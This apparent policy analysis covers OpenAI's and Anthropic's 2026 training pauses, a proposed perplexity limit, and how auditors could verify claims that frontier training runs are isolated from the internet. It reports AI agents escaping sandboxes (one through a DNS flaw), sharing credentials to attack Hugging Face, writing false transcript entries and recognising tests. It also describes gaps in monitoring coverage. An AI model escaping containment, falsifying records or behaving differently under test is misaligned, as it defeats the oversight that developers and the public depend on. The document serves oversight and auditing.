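The framework required OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra if the model's safeguards fell short of the "sufficiently minimize" standard. Jain didn't say what would meet that standard or how far short the model fell. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, but outsiders still can't tell which problems in GPT-6.1 it fixed. An assessor should ask for both models' results on the deciding test, along with the pass mark and when OpenAI set it.

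The news came a day before AI executives met President Trump in Washington and OpenAI held its annual developer conference, which gives some reason to suspect that the delay was meant to win good publicity. But the Wall Street Journal had reported the delay first, and a company that only wanted good publicity could have found an easier way to get it than withholding a model.

OpenAI stopped the model's release before it began, but KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* describes the decision as a halt to the model's "rollout", which suggests that customers had begun to receive it. Recalling a model that customers already use would have shown much more willingness to accept losses.

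### Anthropic's announcements of 30 November

Anthropic had already paused some work in the summer. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, pointed out that the company had said it would not need to pause if its safety guardrails were followed. Either staff had not followed the guardrails, or the guardrails were not enough. Either way, incidents prompted the decision, as they did OpenAI's pauses in July and September.

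In his November essay, Amodei announced or described four decisions that are easy to confuse:

| Decision | What it affects | Reason given | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay pre-training | A model that doesn't exist yet | Security of the weights; alignment | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Hold back general releases | Some new frontier models | Filters against misuse below the standard needed | Until the filters improve |
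| Limit internal deployment | One frontier model | More testing; stronger monitoring and controls | Not stated |
| Wait before using a new model to improve its successors | Each model that advances the frontier | To slow AI's contribution to its own development | 14 days, as a trial |

Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, conflates three of these measures, reporting that Anthropic delayed its latest model's release and limited employees' use of it for six weeks. But the six-week delay applies to the start of training, before there is a model for customers to misuse or employees to use. Scripps News correctly separates the training delay from the pause in releases.

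Delaying training, holding back a release and limiting internal deployment reduce different security risks. If Anthropic delays training, there are no new weights to steal in the meantime. If it holds back a release, customers can't misuse the finished model, but its weights can still be stolen and staff may be using it. Limiting internal deployment reduces the danger from the agent's own actions but does little to reduce the risk of theft.

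Amodei writes that Anthropic delayed training to hold itself to a higher standard, not because of an incident or a credible concern about one. He says the company will extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to security, alignment, monitoring and safeguards, and it is now moving more than 100 others, as Mathur reports. These transfers are a better sign of seriousness than the delay, because they take people away from training and improving models.

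Anthropic's plan did not require the delay, and the threshold the company declared met on 10 November apparently did not trigger it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, quotes an investor filing of 26 October in which Anthropic said it had "recently" decided to delay pre-training a new base model "for more than a month". If that is the same delay, as the post assumes, management decided on it at least 15 days before telling investors that the threshold had been met.

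The framework came closer to requiring the release pause than the internal restriction. Anthropic had promised to keep its existing protections for dangerous models, including filters against misuse, at least as robust as they were. But Amodei describes a stricter standard, which the company believes more capable models require. Anthropic could have satisfied the policy without the internal restriction by describing its controls accurately and reporting any significant change.

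Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't verify the training delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when training begins. The post still accepts that something in the schedule changed, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It also notes that Anthropic kept releasing products, including Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. An internal schedule from before October, showing the computing power booked for the run, would resolve most of the doubt about the delay.

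Amodei calls the six-week delay substantial, but Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise isn't reliable evidence of what investors thought of the delay, because an index provider was adding the stock to its global indexes at the close, which forces some funds to buy.

An earlier delay appears to have been a bigger setback. In October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as Tech Trenches quotes him. That same February, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause.

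### How far conduct supports either side

| Case in 2026 | Did the framework require it? | Did an incident force it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's removal of its pledge, February | No | No |
| OpenAI's halt, July | Possibly, if the model was Critical | Yes |
| OpenAI's pauses, August | Probably, if Astra was already Critical | Partly |
| Anthropic's pause of some training, summer | No clear requirement | Yes |
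| OpenAI's pause, September | Possibly, if the models were Critical and poorly protected | Yes |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Only if its safeguards fell short | None reported |
| Anthropic's training delay, November | No | No, according to Amodei |
| Anthropic's hold on releases | Partly | None reported |
| Anthropic's limit on internal use | No clear requirement | None reported |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | No | No |

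Incidents explain these decisions at least as well as the frameworks do. No model triggered a mandatory pause by crossing a stated threshold. Executives make these decisions at both companies, and the board could object. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic can weigh its mission against profit, but its directors also have duties to shareholders, who have included the general public since November. No outsider could have ordered either company to pause or to extend a pause.

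This record gives some support to Anthropic's argument about competition. By Amodei's account, Anthropic lost much of its lead by holding Mythos back. Rivals don't necessarily wait, either. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 two days into OpenAI's September pause, though it must have planned that launch well before. But delays of a few days to a few months evidently don't remove a company from the frontier. In September, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described Anthropic as the company that was winning the AI race, and OpenAI began releasing Astra, its most capable model at the time, within a week of ending its August pauses. Anthropic's argument would be strongest for longer pauses, but the record contains none.

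Anthropic has accepted several delays since the pledge ended, so critics can't claim that it stopped being careful. But they no longer have the assurance that it will delay when it would rather not. The closest test came in November 2026, when Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, although its central monitoring of AI development was not due until January. A rule of "adequate protections or pause" would have required the company to stop or explain publicly why its existing protections were adequate, whereas the new policy allowed it to say that it was evaluating the implications.

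That makes it harder to hold the company to account, although the old rule might not have produced a pause. Anthropic wrote the definition of "adequate" and could have revised it, as it had revised other parts of the policy. But it would have had to do so in public, just before its stock market listing.

In place of the old pledge, Amodei writes that he believes AI can be built safely, and "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei explains neither why he believes this nor how he would discover that he was wrong. The new commitment depends on what the company's leaders believe, whereas the old one depended on protections that someone could inspect, at least in principle.

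### Waiting periods

If no company wants to stop alone, the obvious remedy is a rule for all of them. In September, Amodei called for common standards and limits on the rate of progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explained that pacing means taking enough time to make models safe and having outsiders confirm it, not halting training. He noted that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

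Amodei's November essay goes further, proposing a law that would let regulators block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. This closely resembles the pledge Anthropic gave up in February, except that it would apply to every company, and regulators, not Anthropic, would judge compliance. Amodei also considered limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research. According to Johnson, he prefers blocking training because it gives companies a reason to develop better safeguards.

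The same law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help improve future ones. Anthropic's own trial of such a wait lasts 14 days, though the company may lengthen it later. The wait doesn't apply to work on security, alignment or safety once Anthropic has cleared the model for internal use.

Suppose a company needs four months to get from one frontier model to the next, and the wait holds up the whole process. A 14-day wait would then lengthen the cycle by about 11%, and a 90-day wait by about 74%. The real effect would be smaller, since researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime. Releases can also be closer together. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out 48 days after Opus 5.5. If a 60-day wait had started when Opus 5.5 came out, these newer models would have arrived before researchers could use Opus 5.5 to improve future ones.

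The exemption for safety work would be the hardest part of the 14-day rule to check. A method for making a model follow instructions more reliably counts as alignment research, but it also makes the model better at long tasks. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic itself decides which work is exempt. An assessor would need the date training ended, a log of every project that used the model in the following two weeks, and the reason for classing each project as safety work.

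Karpf's objection is more basic. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but rejects the idea that the industry should police itself, least of all led by the company that is ahead. Amodei partly agrees, saying that voluntary commitments are not enough and that one careless company could endanger the public. Zvi supports much of the proposed law but doubts that testing and auditing will have "teeth". The major companies already test their models and let others test them, so a new requirement would matter only if a bad result could stop a model.

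### A shared limit based on prediction

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different trigger on 22 November. Language models learn by predicting the next token in a text, and perplexity measures how badly they do it. The usual calculation starts with the log-perplexity:

L = -(ln p1 + ln p2 + ... + ln pN) / N

Here p1 to pN are the probabilities the model gave to the N tokens that actually came next. Perplexity is e^L. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69, and lower values mean better predictions.

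On OpenAI's main test set, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). OpenAI saw what Pachocki calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics in models that scored below 0.8. A model at about 0.76 began solving open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects more such abilities between 0.68 and 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be.

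Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit that none of them will cross until people can understand and monitor AI better. They might wait, for example, for a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. A limit based on perplexity could take effect earlier than a capability threshold, before a dangerous ability appears, because a company can measure perplexity during pre-training, when the model has not yet practised with any tools.

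Perplexity would be a poor limit by itself because it misses improvements from post-training. Zvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, although they are almost three years apart. The time horizon grew roughly 90-fold between those two models, from four minutes to about six hours. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning raises a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity, and he proposes using "other measurements" as well. A limit for agents would have to rely heavily on those other measurements.

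Comparing companies is also difficult. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the logarithms in the formula add up to -90 for both. If the first model divides the passage into 100 tokens and the second into 125, the first scores 0.90 and the second 0.72. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference, but the companies would still have to test their models on the same text. OpenAI's published figures come from its private code, which it is unlikely to share with competitors.

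There is still no agreement. Pachocki's post doesn't specify the milestone, how it would be measured, or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Altman has endorsed the idea, but The Vanguard USA found no other developer that had agreed to it. OpenAI gave up some advantage by publishing the scores, since rivals now know how far its training has come. But Pachocki proposes a limit that developers would adopt together, so until others join, OpenAI can train a model past 0.7 without breaking any promise.

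## What an independent audit would have to examine

A shared limit on training, a law or a company's promise to pause does little if nobody outside the company can check what happens inside it. In an independent audit, a body the company does not control examines the company's claims using non-public evidence and states a conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for auditing AI companies, in which auditors verify a company's claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

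For each security control, an auditor would have to determine whether it exists, whether it worked throughout the audit period, and whether it is adequate for the agents it has to stop. A control can meet the first two conditions and fail the third. For example, a network filter might run all year exactly as documented and still have a flaw that the company's newest model finds in an afternoon.

### What ordinary certificates cover

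Companies often present SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates as evidence of good security. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a service company's controls. A Type I report covers the design of those controls on one date, while a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. An ISO 27001 certificate confirms that a company has a functioning system for identifying its information security risks, choosing controls and reviewing them.

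These documents mainly help with the first two questions. They help much less with the third, because the company largely defines the scope and assesses its own risks, and neither scheme specifies how capable an attacker the controls must stop. Neither requires the auditor to attack the controls with the company's strongest model. A package service with passwords, logs and timely updates could pass under both schemes and still have an unknown flaw that an agent could find, as OpenAI's agents did.

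Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the framework's security controls align with both standards. A company can declare alignment without the outside review that certification requires. OpenAI also writes that emerging standards such as ISO 42001, which covers the management of AI systems, informed its approach to safety risks, but that statement gives an auditor nothing to test. Certificates do save time, because an auditor can rely on them for routine matters, such as closing the accounts of people who leave, and concentrate on the agents.

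### Fixing the claim and the systems it covers

On 23 October, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported the claim that no frontier training run can reach the internet. On 18 November, OpenAI wrote that it considered training with "no live internet access" the responsible approach. An auditor can't test either statement until someone defines its terms.

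An audit of training environments would have to cover evaluations as well as training runs. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being evaluated, so an audit limited to training runs would have missed them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes containment for both, which gives the auditor grounds to include evaluations.

The definition of "frontier" determines which models the audit covers. OpenAI's monitoring rules set the threshold at GPT-5.6 Sol in August and, for complete coverage, at GPT-6 Astra in October. The auditor should use the lower threshold, GPT-5.6 Sol, because the higher one could exclude models like the prototype behind the July attack.

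The word "live" still allows stored copies of internet material. A machine has to fetch those copies, and it may be connected to both the internet and the agents' environment. The package service that OpenAI's agents broke through was such a machine.

To determine whether a run could reach the internet, an audit would have to include serious attempts to break out, because even complete network records could show only that no run had done so.

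With a start date taken from the restart of training, the auditor might write:

> From 1 October to 30 November 2026, no training or evaluation run of a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol could exchange data, directly or through another machine, with any system outside the isolated research network.

OpenAI has not made the claim in these words and might object to some of them. It is better to discuss any objections before the tests.

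The auditor then lists every system the claim depends on. The list needs to include the sandboxes, virtual machines and network boundaries that OpenAI describes, as well as the stores of copied material, staff computers that connect to the cluster, any contractor that runs tests, and DNS, the service that translates web names into numeric addresses. DNS is easy to overlook because it looks harmless, but according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, the agent that escaped in September got out through a DNS configuration flaw.

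A list from the company may omit a cluster, by accident or on purpose. The auditor can check it using what Brundage and colleagues call compute accounting, which tracks how the company uses its computing power. If a company has 100,000 AI chips and the listed work accounts for 97% of their running time, the equivalent of 3,000 chips is doing something the auditor hasn't seen.

### Choosing the criteria

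The auditor should write down the pass marks before seeing any results, because otherwise it is tempting to accept whatever the tests find. Brundage and colleagues note that nobody has yet produced generally accepted criteria for frontier AI that are detailed enough. The auditor has to assemble them from laws, standards and the company's own statements. For the no-internet claim, a reasonable set would be:

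- No agent makes an outside connection in any test.
- Every route out has two blocks, each sufficient alone.
- Monitors raise an alert within 30 minutes of an escape.
- Output stops within 35 seconds of an order.
- No agent can alter the records.

All five build on things OpenAI has said it does, aims for or recommends, so the company could hardly call them unfair.

### How much access the auditor needs

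Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, so an auditor could conclude with very high assurance that a company's security is terrible. The table summarises the access each level needs, and each column also includes the access listed in the columns to its left.

| | AAL-1, limited | AAL-2, moderate | AAL-3, high | AAL-4, very high |
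|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Documents | Company's written statements; overview of safeguards | Safety cases, decision records, past incidents | Anything, including internal messages about safety | Same, for several separate audit teams |
| Interviews | Key staff | Staff in safety, security, policy and product | Everyone relevant | At short notice |
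| Logs | None specified | Samples from training and testing; computing records | Detailed logs with cryptographic proof of origin | Tamper-evident logs on all infrastructure |
| Models | Several versions of one system, through an interface | Partial view of the internals of key systems, with safeguards removable | Full access to all models, released or not | Inspection of weights and settings in use |
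| Live tests | Limited attacks | Extensive attacks; reruns of company tests | Continuous automated monitoring | Unannounced inspections; attacks on the audit's own tools |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, but it would be nearly useless for checking the no-internet claim, because an auditor who only sends questions to a model never examines the network on which the company trains it. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, the auditor can sample logs and compare practice with documents, but has to assume that the samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. Checking a claim about every run requires AAL-3, at which an auditor can examine any system and would probably notice a major undisclosed run. AAL-4 is for situations in which one side assumes that the other will cheat, such as an agreement between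 the United States and China.

Their rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if companies and funders invested heavily and soon. So an auditor working today can probably offer moderate assurance about the runs on the list and should not imply more.

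Much of this access is practical only inside the company's offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside evaluators get the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, and that the company give a specific reason for each refusal. The two such assessments it describes were much narrower. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. After the Hugging Face attack, the investigators at OpenAI had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data, so they could not have audited the network's isolation.

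If a company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse conclusion, as auditors in other fields do. For example, if OpenAI withheld the records of its package service, the auditor would report that the service's isolation was unproven.

### Testing the isolation

The auditor checks whether the isolation exists by reading the network rules and then trying to break them. From inside a sandbox, the auditor tries to request a web page, look up a domain name, install a program and contact a neighbouring task. Every attempt should fail and appear in the network records. If a blocked attempt leaves no record, the monitoring isn't working.

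An auditor would find it harder to establish whether the isolation lasted the whole period, because an engineer can change a rule in a minute and change it back the next day. Suppose someone relaxed a filter on three of the 61 days from 1 October to 30 November. An auditor who checks ten random days has a 42% chance of picking at least one of the three. An automatic record of every change that nobody can edit is much better evidence than these spot checks.

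The auditor should examine exceptions just as closely. In August, OpenAI assessed workloads individually before letting them resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The auditor can ask for each approval and check that the workload still matches it. Interviews also help, because engineers will often know which restrictions get in their way and what people do about them.

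The agents' transcripts aren't sufficient evidence, since METR found false entries in some of the July transcripts. According to The Indian Express's summary of guidelines from September, OpenAI recommends write-once storage for transcripts. That stops anyone from changing an entry later, but an agent can still write a false one. The auditor should therefore compare a random sample of transcripts with network records from separate machines.

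OpenAI added two independent blocks after the September escape, and an auditor has to test them separately, because attacks that fail while both are running don't show that either would be enough alone. The auditor can build an isolated copy of the environment, switch off one block at a time and repeat the attacks.

The control also depends on staff. The auditor could stage an escape at three in the morning and record when the alert goes off, when a person makes a decision, when the order to stop is given and when output ends. OpenAI's 35 seconds cover only the time between the order and the end of output.

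To estimate what OpenAI's monitoring misses in frontier training, an auditor would need people to read a random sample of the training activity that OpenAI's AI reviewer had cleared. OpenAI's random 5% sample of unflagged activity doesn't cover frontier training. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, that sampling happens at the first detectors, which frontier training runs skip to go straight to review by an AI model.

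### What a sample of tests proves

Suppose an auditor runs n independent tests and no agent gets out. If the true chance of an escape in each test is p, the chance of n clean results is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p for which that chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

| Clean tests | Escape rate could still be as high as |
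|---|---|
| 30 | About 1 in 10 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

A single escape in n tests raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the auditor would need about 47,000 tests to support a limit of 1 in 10,000.

When failures are more common, the auditor should report a range. If q is the share of n tests that failed, the Wilson interval, a standard method, gives the range as

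(q + z²/2n ± z√(q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For the AISI study in which 10 of 122 runs included unsanctioned actions, the formula gives a range of 4.5% to 14.4%. The top of the range is three times the bottom, so a study of this size can establish that there is a problem but not how large it is.

Even a limit of 1 in 10,000 would not show that "no run" escapes. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July tests, and 50,000 runs would produce five escapes on average at that limit. More tests can lower the limit but never bring it to zero, so an absolute claim also needs support from the system's design. If no cable or radio link connects a cluster to anything outside, the argument for isolation depends much less on counting tests.

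Large samples are expensive, too. In a recent AISI test, GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack on a simulated network cost $168. At that price, 30,000 attempts would cost about $5 million, which is comparable to the estimated cost of a year at AAL-3.

An audit should report how often attacks succeed both on a single try and over repeated tries. Bengio and colleagues found in 2025 that prompt injections succeed about half the time when attackers have ten tries. If the tries were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would have about a 6.7% chance. An auditor who made one try per attack would then report that the safeguards worked about 93% of the time, even though an attacker with ten tries would beat them about half the time.

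### Why agents break the assumption of independence

The 3/n rule works only if the result of one test has no bearing on the result of another. Agents violate this condition in at least two ways. Copies of the same model tend to try the same approaches, so all 30,000 may miss a route that a different model would find. Agents can also help one another. In July, they shared working credentials on their message board, which let agents that had found nothing themselves join the attack.

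A standard correction estimates how many independent tests a set of related tests is worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here m is the number of tests in each group and r is the correlation between results within a group, from 0 to 1. Suppose an auditor runs 30,000 tests in 300 groups of 100, and r is 0.1. The tests then provide as much information as about 2,750 independent tests, and the limit on the escape rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 900. If the results within each group are always identical, the 30,000 tests provide only as much information as 300 independent tests.

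The auditor can make the tests more independent by varying the models, instructions and starting points, and by wiping the environment between tests. Agents that can communicate should count as a single test. By that rule, the July attack, with 1,200 agents on the message board, was one test, and 300 clean tests of that kind would require 360,000 agents.

The auditor also has to know whether the tests were random runs of ordinary work or deliberate attacks. Random runs show how often agents get out of the network unprompted, while deliberate attacks show whether a way out exists for an agent that looks for one. The escape rate from one kind of test can't substitute for the rate from the other, because an agent that never tries to leave will produce clean results even in an insecure network.

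### Judging whether it is enough

After establishing which controls work and how often they might fail, the auditor has to decide whether they are good enough for the agents inside. The best document to start from is a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Stelling and colleagues explain that for frontier AI, the argument is typically that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it has the ability, or that it is unlikely to attempt harm.

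The no-internet claim relies on safeguards. Its safety case would need evidence for four statements:

- The company knows every route out of the environment.
- Two independent blocks close each route.
- The strongest available model has tried to escape, with plenty of time, and failed.
- If an agent escapes anyway, staff will stop it before it does serious damage.

An auditor should look for the claim that the others most depend on, which here is OpenAI's claim to know every route. Nobody can block or test a route they haven't thought of. OpenAI's own attacking agents found new paths to the internet, which is a reason to doubt that its list is complete. An independent team could search for routes without seeing the list. If most of the routes it found were missing from the list, the safety case would fail.

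Outside review of a safety case can work. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue its own goals while hiding them from its developers. The reviewers used a structured method called Assurance 2.0 and raised important concerns. They warn that companies writing their own safety cases are subject to confirmation bias and conflicting incentives.

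*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes methods for building safety cases as at an early stage and treats it as an open question whether such cases suit a technology that changes this fast. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star", and its September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. It also said its determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, so an auditor should ask how many were reviewed.

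### When a stronger model makes the result stale

A recent AISI test shows how quickly a good security result can become outdated. AISI and the security company SpecterOps built Zero Energy, a simulated network of a company doing sensitive research, without planting a route for attackers to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. An auditor who had tested the network only with Sol could have recorded thousands of failed attacks and calculated a 3/n limit that was correct for Sol but did not apply to its successor.

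The two Astra models also differ in speed, which the success rate doesn't measure. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, and GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4. A team that needs a day to notice an intruder might catch the first model but not the second, so auditors should record how long an attack takes as well as whether it works.

For the test, AISI switched off the models' safeguards and some of Windows' protections, and no security staff were watching the network. The test therefore doesn't show that these models can break into any well-defended company. An official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre made the same point, though he thought the results changed the risk for all organisations.

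The model at the end of a training run is usually stronger than any the company had at the start, so nobody can test the isolation in advance against the agent it will have to contain. OpenAI's September guidelines suggest doing a safety analysis and then repeatedly using checkpoints from the run to attack the environment. An auditor should ask for the results at several points in the run and look for a trend, such as later checkpoints getting past the first block more often.

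### Reporting the result

Brundage and colleagues want an audit report to state the audit's scope and exclusions, the level of assurance, the conclusions and any reservations, the reasoning, and the recommendations. The company may correct factual errors in a draft, but the auditor should keep its objections on file. The board gets the full report, while the public may get a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. AEF-1, a first standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, covers disclosure of who did the evaluation, its scope, and the limits on access and publication.

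The conclusion should answer the three questions separately. With invented results, it might read:

> The isolation existed on every listed system and worked on 59 of 61 days. On the other two, a filter was off for five hours in total, and the network records contain no outside connection from then. No agent escaped in 3,000 varied tests, which limits the escape rate to about 1 in 1,000 for the models tested. These results do not rule out a run reaching the internet. The assurance level is moderate (AAL-2). This conclusion expires when the company trains a stronger model or changes the network.

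An audit's expiry condition matters as much as its result. Brundage and colleagues propose that a conclusion lapse automatically when its assumptions stop being true. They would examine slow-moving areas like governance once or twice a year, review major events as they happen, and monitor fast-changing settings continuously. Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to work continuously and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by a factor of 1.7 in a quarter and eight in a year, so an annual audit of containment would be out of date for most of the year.

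### How audits go wrong

A company can narrow an audit's scope until the result is accurate but unimportant. Brundage and colleagues describe audits that cover the best-behaved product but miss a riskier internal one, or that examine the public interface but not the machines that store the weights. A reader can check for this by asking whether the audit would have caught the company's recent incidents. An audit limited to training would have missed the attack on Hugging Face, and one limited to isolated environments would have missed the agent in Australia's Medicare portal, which had web access as part of its job.

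A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats this as part of a wider problem of models undermining attempts to control them, which it calls a major challenge for safety testing in practice. OpenAI's guidelines suggest tracking how often models recognise tests and setting thresholds that block further progress. An auditor could also leave an unannounced fake exit in ordinary training runs and compare how often agents use it there and in labelled tests. If they used it much more often in training, the labelled tests would be understating the problem. If they never used it in either setting, they might be well behaved or might have recognised the trap.

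Redactions can remove a report's reservations and leave its reassuring parts. Charnock and colleagues would let a company remove only narrowly defined sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction affects the conclusions. If that statement is missing, readers should assume that a redaction might matter. Anthropic's August report doesn't show which six of its ten controls had caveats removed, so readers have to treat all ten as if each had a caveat.

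The evaluators' own equipment may be faulty or insecure. In Zero Energy, a misconfigured router let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they reached protected services without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI found and disclosed the error, which makes the rest of its report more credible. Such errors show up when an agent succeeds by a route the designers didn't intend, and the evaluators should then fix the fault and repeat the test. In a containment audit, the evaluator's own laptop could connect an isolated cluster to the internet. Auditors also collect details of unfixed flaws, which would be very useful to a thief. Working on the company's premises with its monitored devices reduces both risks, although the company might then be able to watch the tests.

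Finally, a company may fail to act on a serious problem that an audit finds, just as OpenAI staff understood the alert of 27 June but did not act on it. Charnock and colleagues recommend making a senior employee accountable for the response, publishing a plan for each recommendation, and taking serious unresolved concerns to the board and eventually to a government body. Readers can check whether each finding has an owner, a deadline and a repeat test by the auditor. The weaknesses that METR and Redwood Research reported at OpenAI in October still lacked the repeat test. If the same weakness appears in two consecutive reports, the audit is only recording problems that the company tolerates.

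## Who can audit, and under which rules

Outsiders have so far examined OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents only with the companies' agreement. The companies chose the examiners, negotiated their access, and often controlled part of what they could publish. Laws in Europe and a few American states now limit the companies' freedom to set these terms, but they mostly require companies to document and report things. Illinois is unusual in that it will require a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028.

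### Five kinds of auditor

A good way to judge an auditor's independence is to ask what would happen to it after a harsh report.

A government institute would keep its budget even if its audit criticized a company, since taxpayers fund it. But AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, mostly depend on companies to share models voluntarily, so the company could respond by giving them less access to its next model.

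METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models, according to its *Featured Research* page. In August, METR said it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. No AI company could bankrupt it by ending a project, but METR can't study unreleased models unless their developers invite it. It also has what accountants call a self-review problem, because it grew out of the group that first proposed responsible scaling policies and now assesses companies that follow them.

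Security firms know how to break into networks and buildings, so they are the natural choice for testing protection against theft. But the client pays them and usually decides who reads the report.

Accounting firms have less experience with agents but much stricter rules on independence. At a listed American company, a committee of independent directors hires and dismisses the auditor of its accounts. The auditor can't sell that client most kinds of consulting, its lead partner must hand over the audit after five years, and the company must announce a change of auditor within four business days. Anthropic has been listed since 19 November, so these rules now protect the people who check its revenue, but not those who check its model security. Applying the announcement rule to evaluators would take little effort and would stop a company from quietly dropping one.

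| Auditor | Usual access | Main skill | Who pays | Who can end the work | Can it publish without consent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Models before release | Testing dangerous abilities | Taxpayers | The company, by sharing less; the government | Depends on the agreement |
| Non-profit evaluator | Models, documents, some interviews | Agents' behaviour and monitoring | Donors; companies may provide free model use | The company | Often, with redactions |
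| Security firm | Systems named in the contract | Breaking in | The company | The company | Rarely |
| Accounting firm | Records of the controls in scope | Sampling and documentation | The company | The company, or a board committee for listed companies' accounts | Issues a formal opinion, often to a limited audience |
| Embedded evaluator | From a few approved systems to nearly an employee's | Varies | Varies | The company | Varies by contract |

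### Anthropic's three tiers

Dario Amodei promised in September that Anthropic would let evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. The arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, comes close to that. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic's hardware, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams.

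METR is in the highest of three tiers of evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute in public. Those in the highest tier also get employee-like access.

In October, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio was in the lowest tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards. Johnson later reported that METR, SecureBio and Accenture all had "employee-like access". That overstates SecureBio's access unless Anthropic moved it to a higher tier in the intervening six weeks.

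Accenture, a consulting firm, is a different kind of evaluator. Its AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards and try to make the models misbehave. Accenture and Anthropic expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to expand this capacity, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. But Accenture's main business is helping companies and governments deploy AI, and it would sell less of that help if its findings frightened customers away. The rules for financial auditors exist because of conflicts of interest like this one. An assessor should ask whether the evaluators' pay or promotion depends on the rest of Accenture's business with Anthropic.

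### How far OpenAI has carried out its pledge

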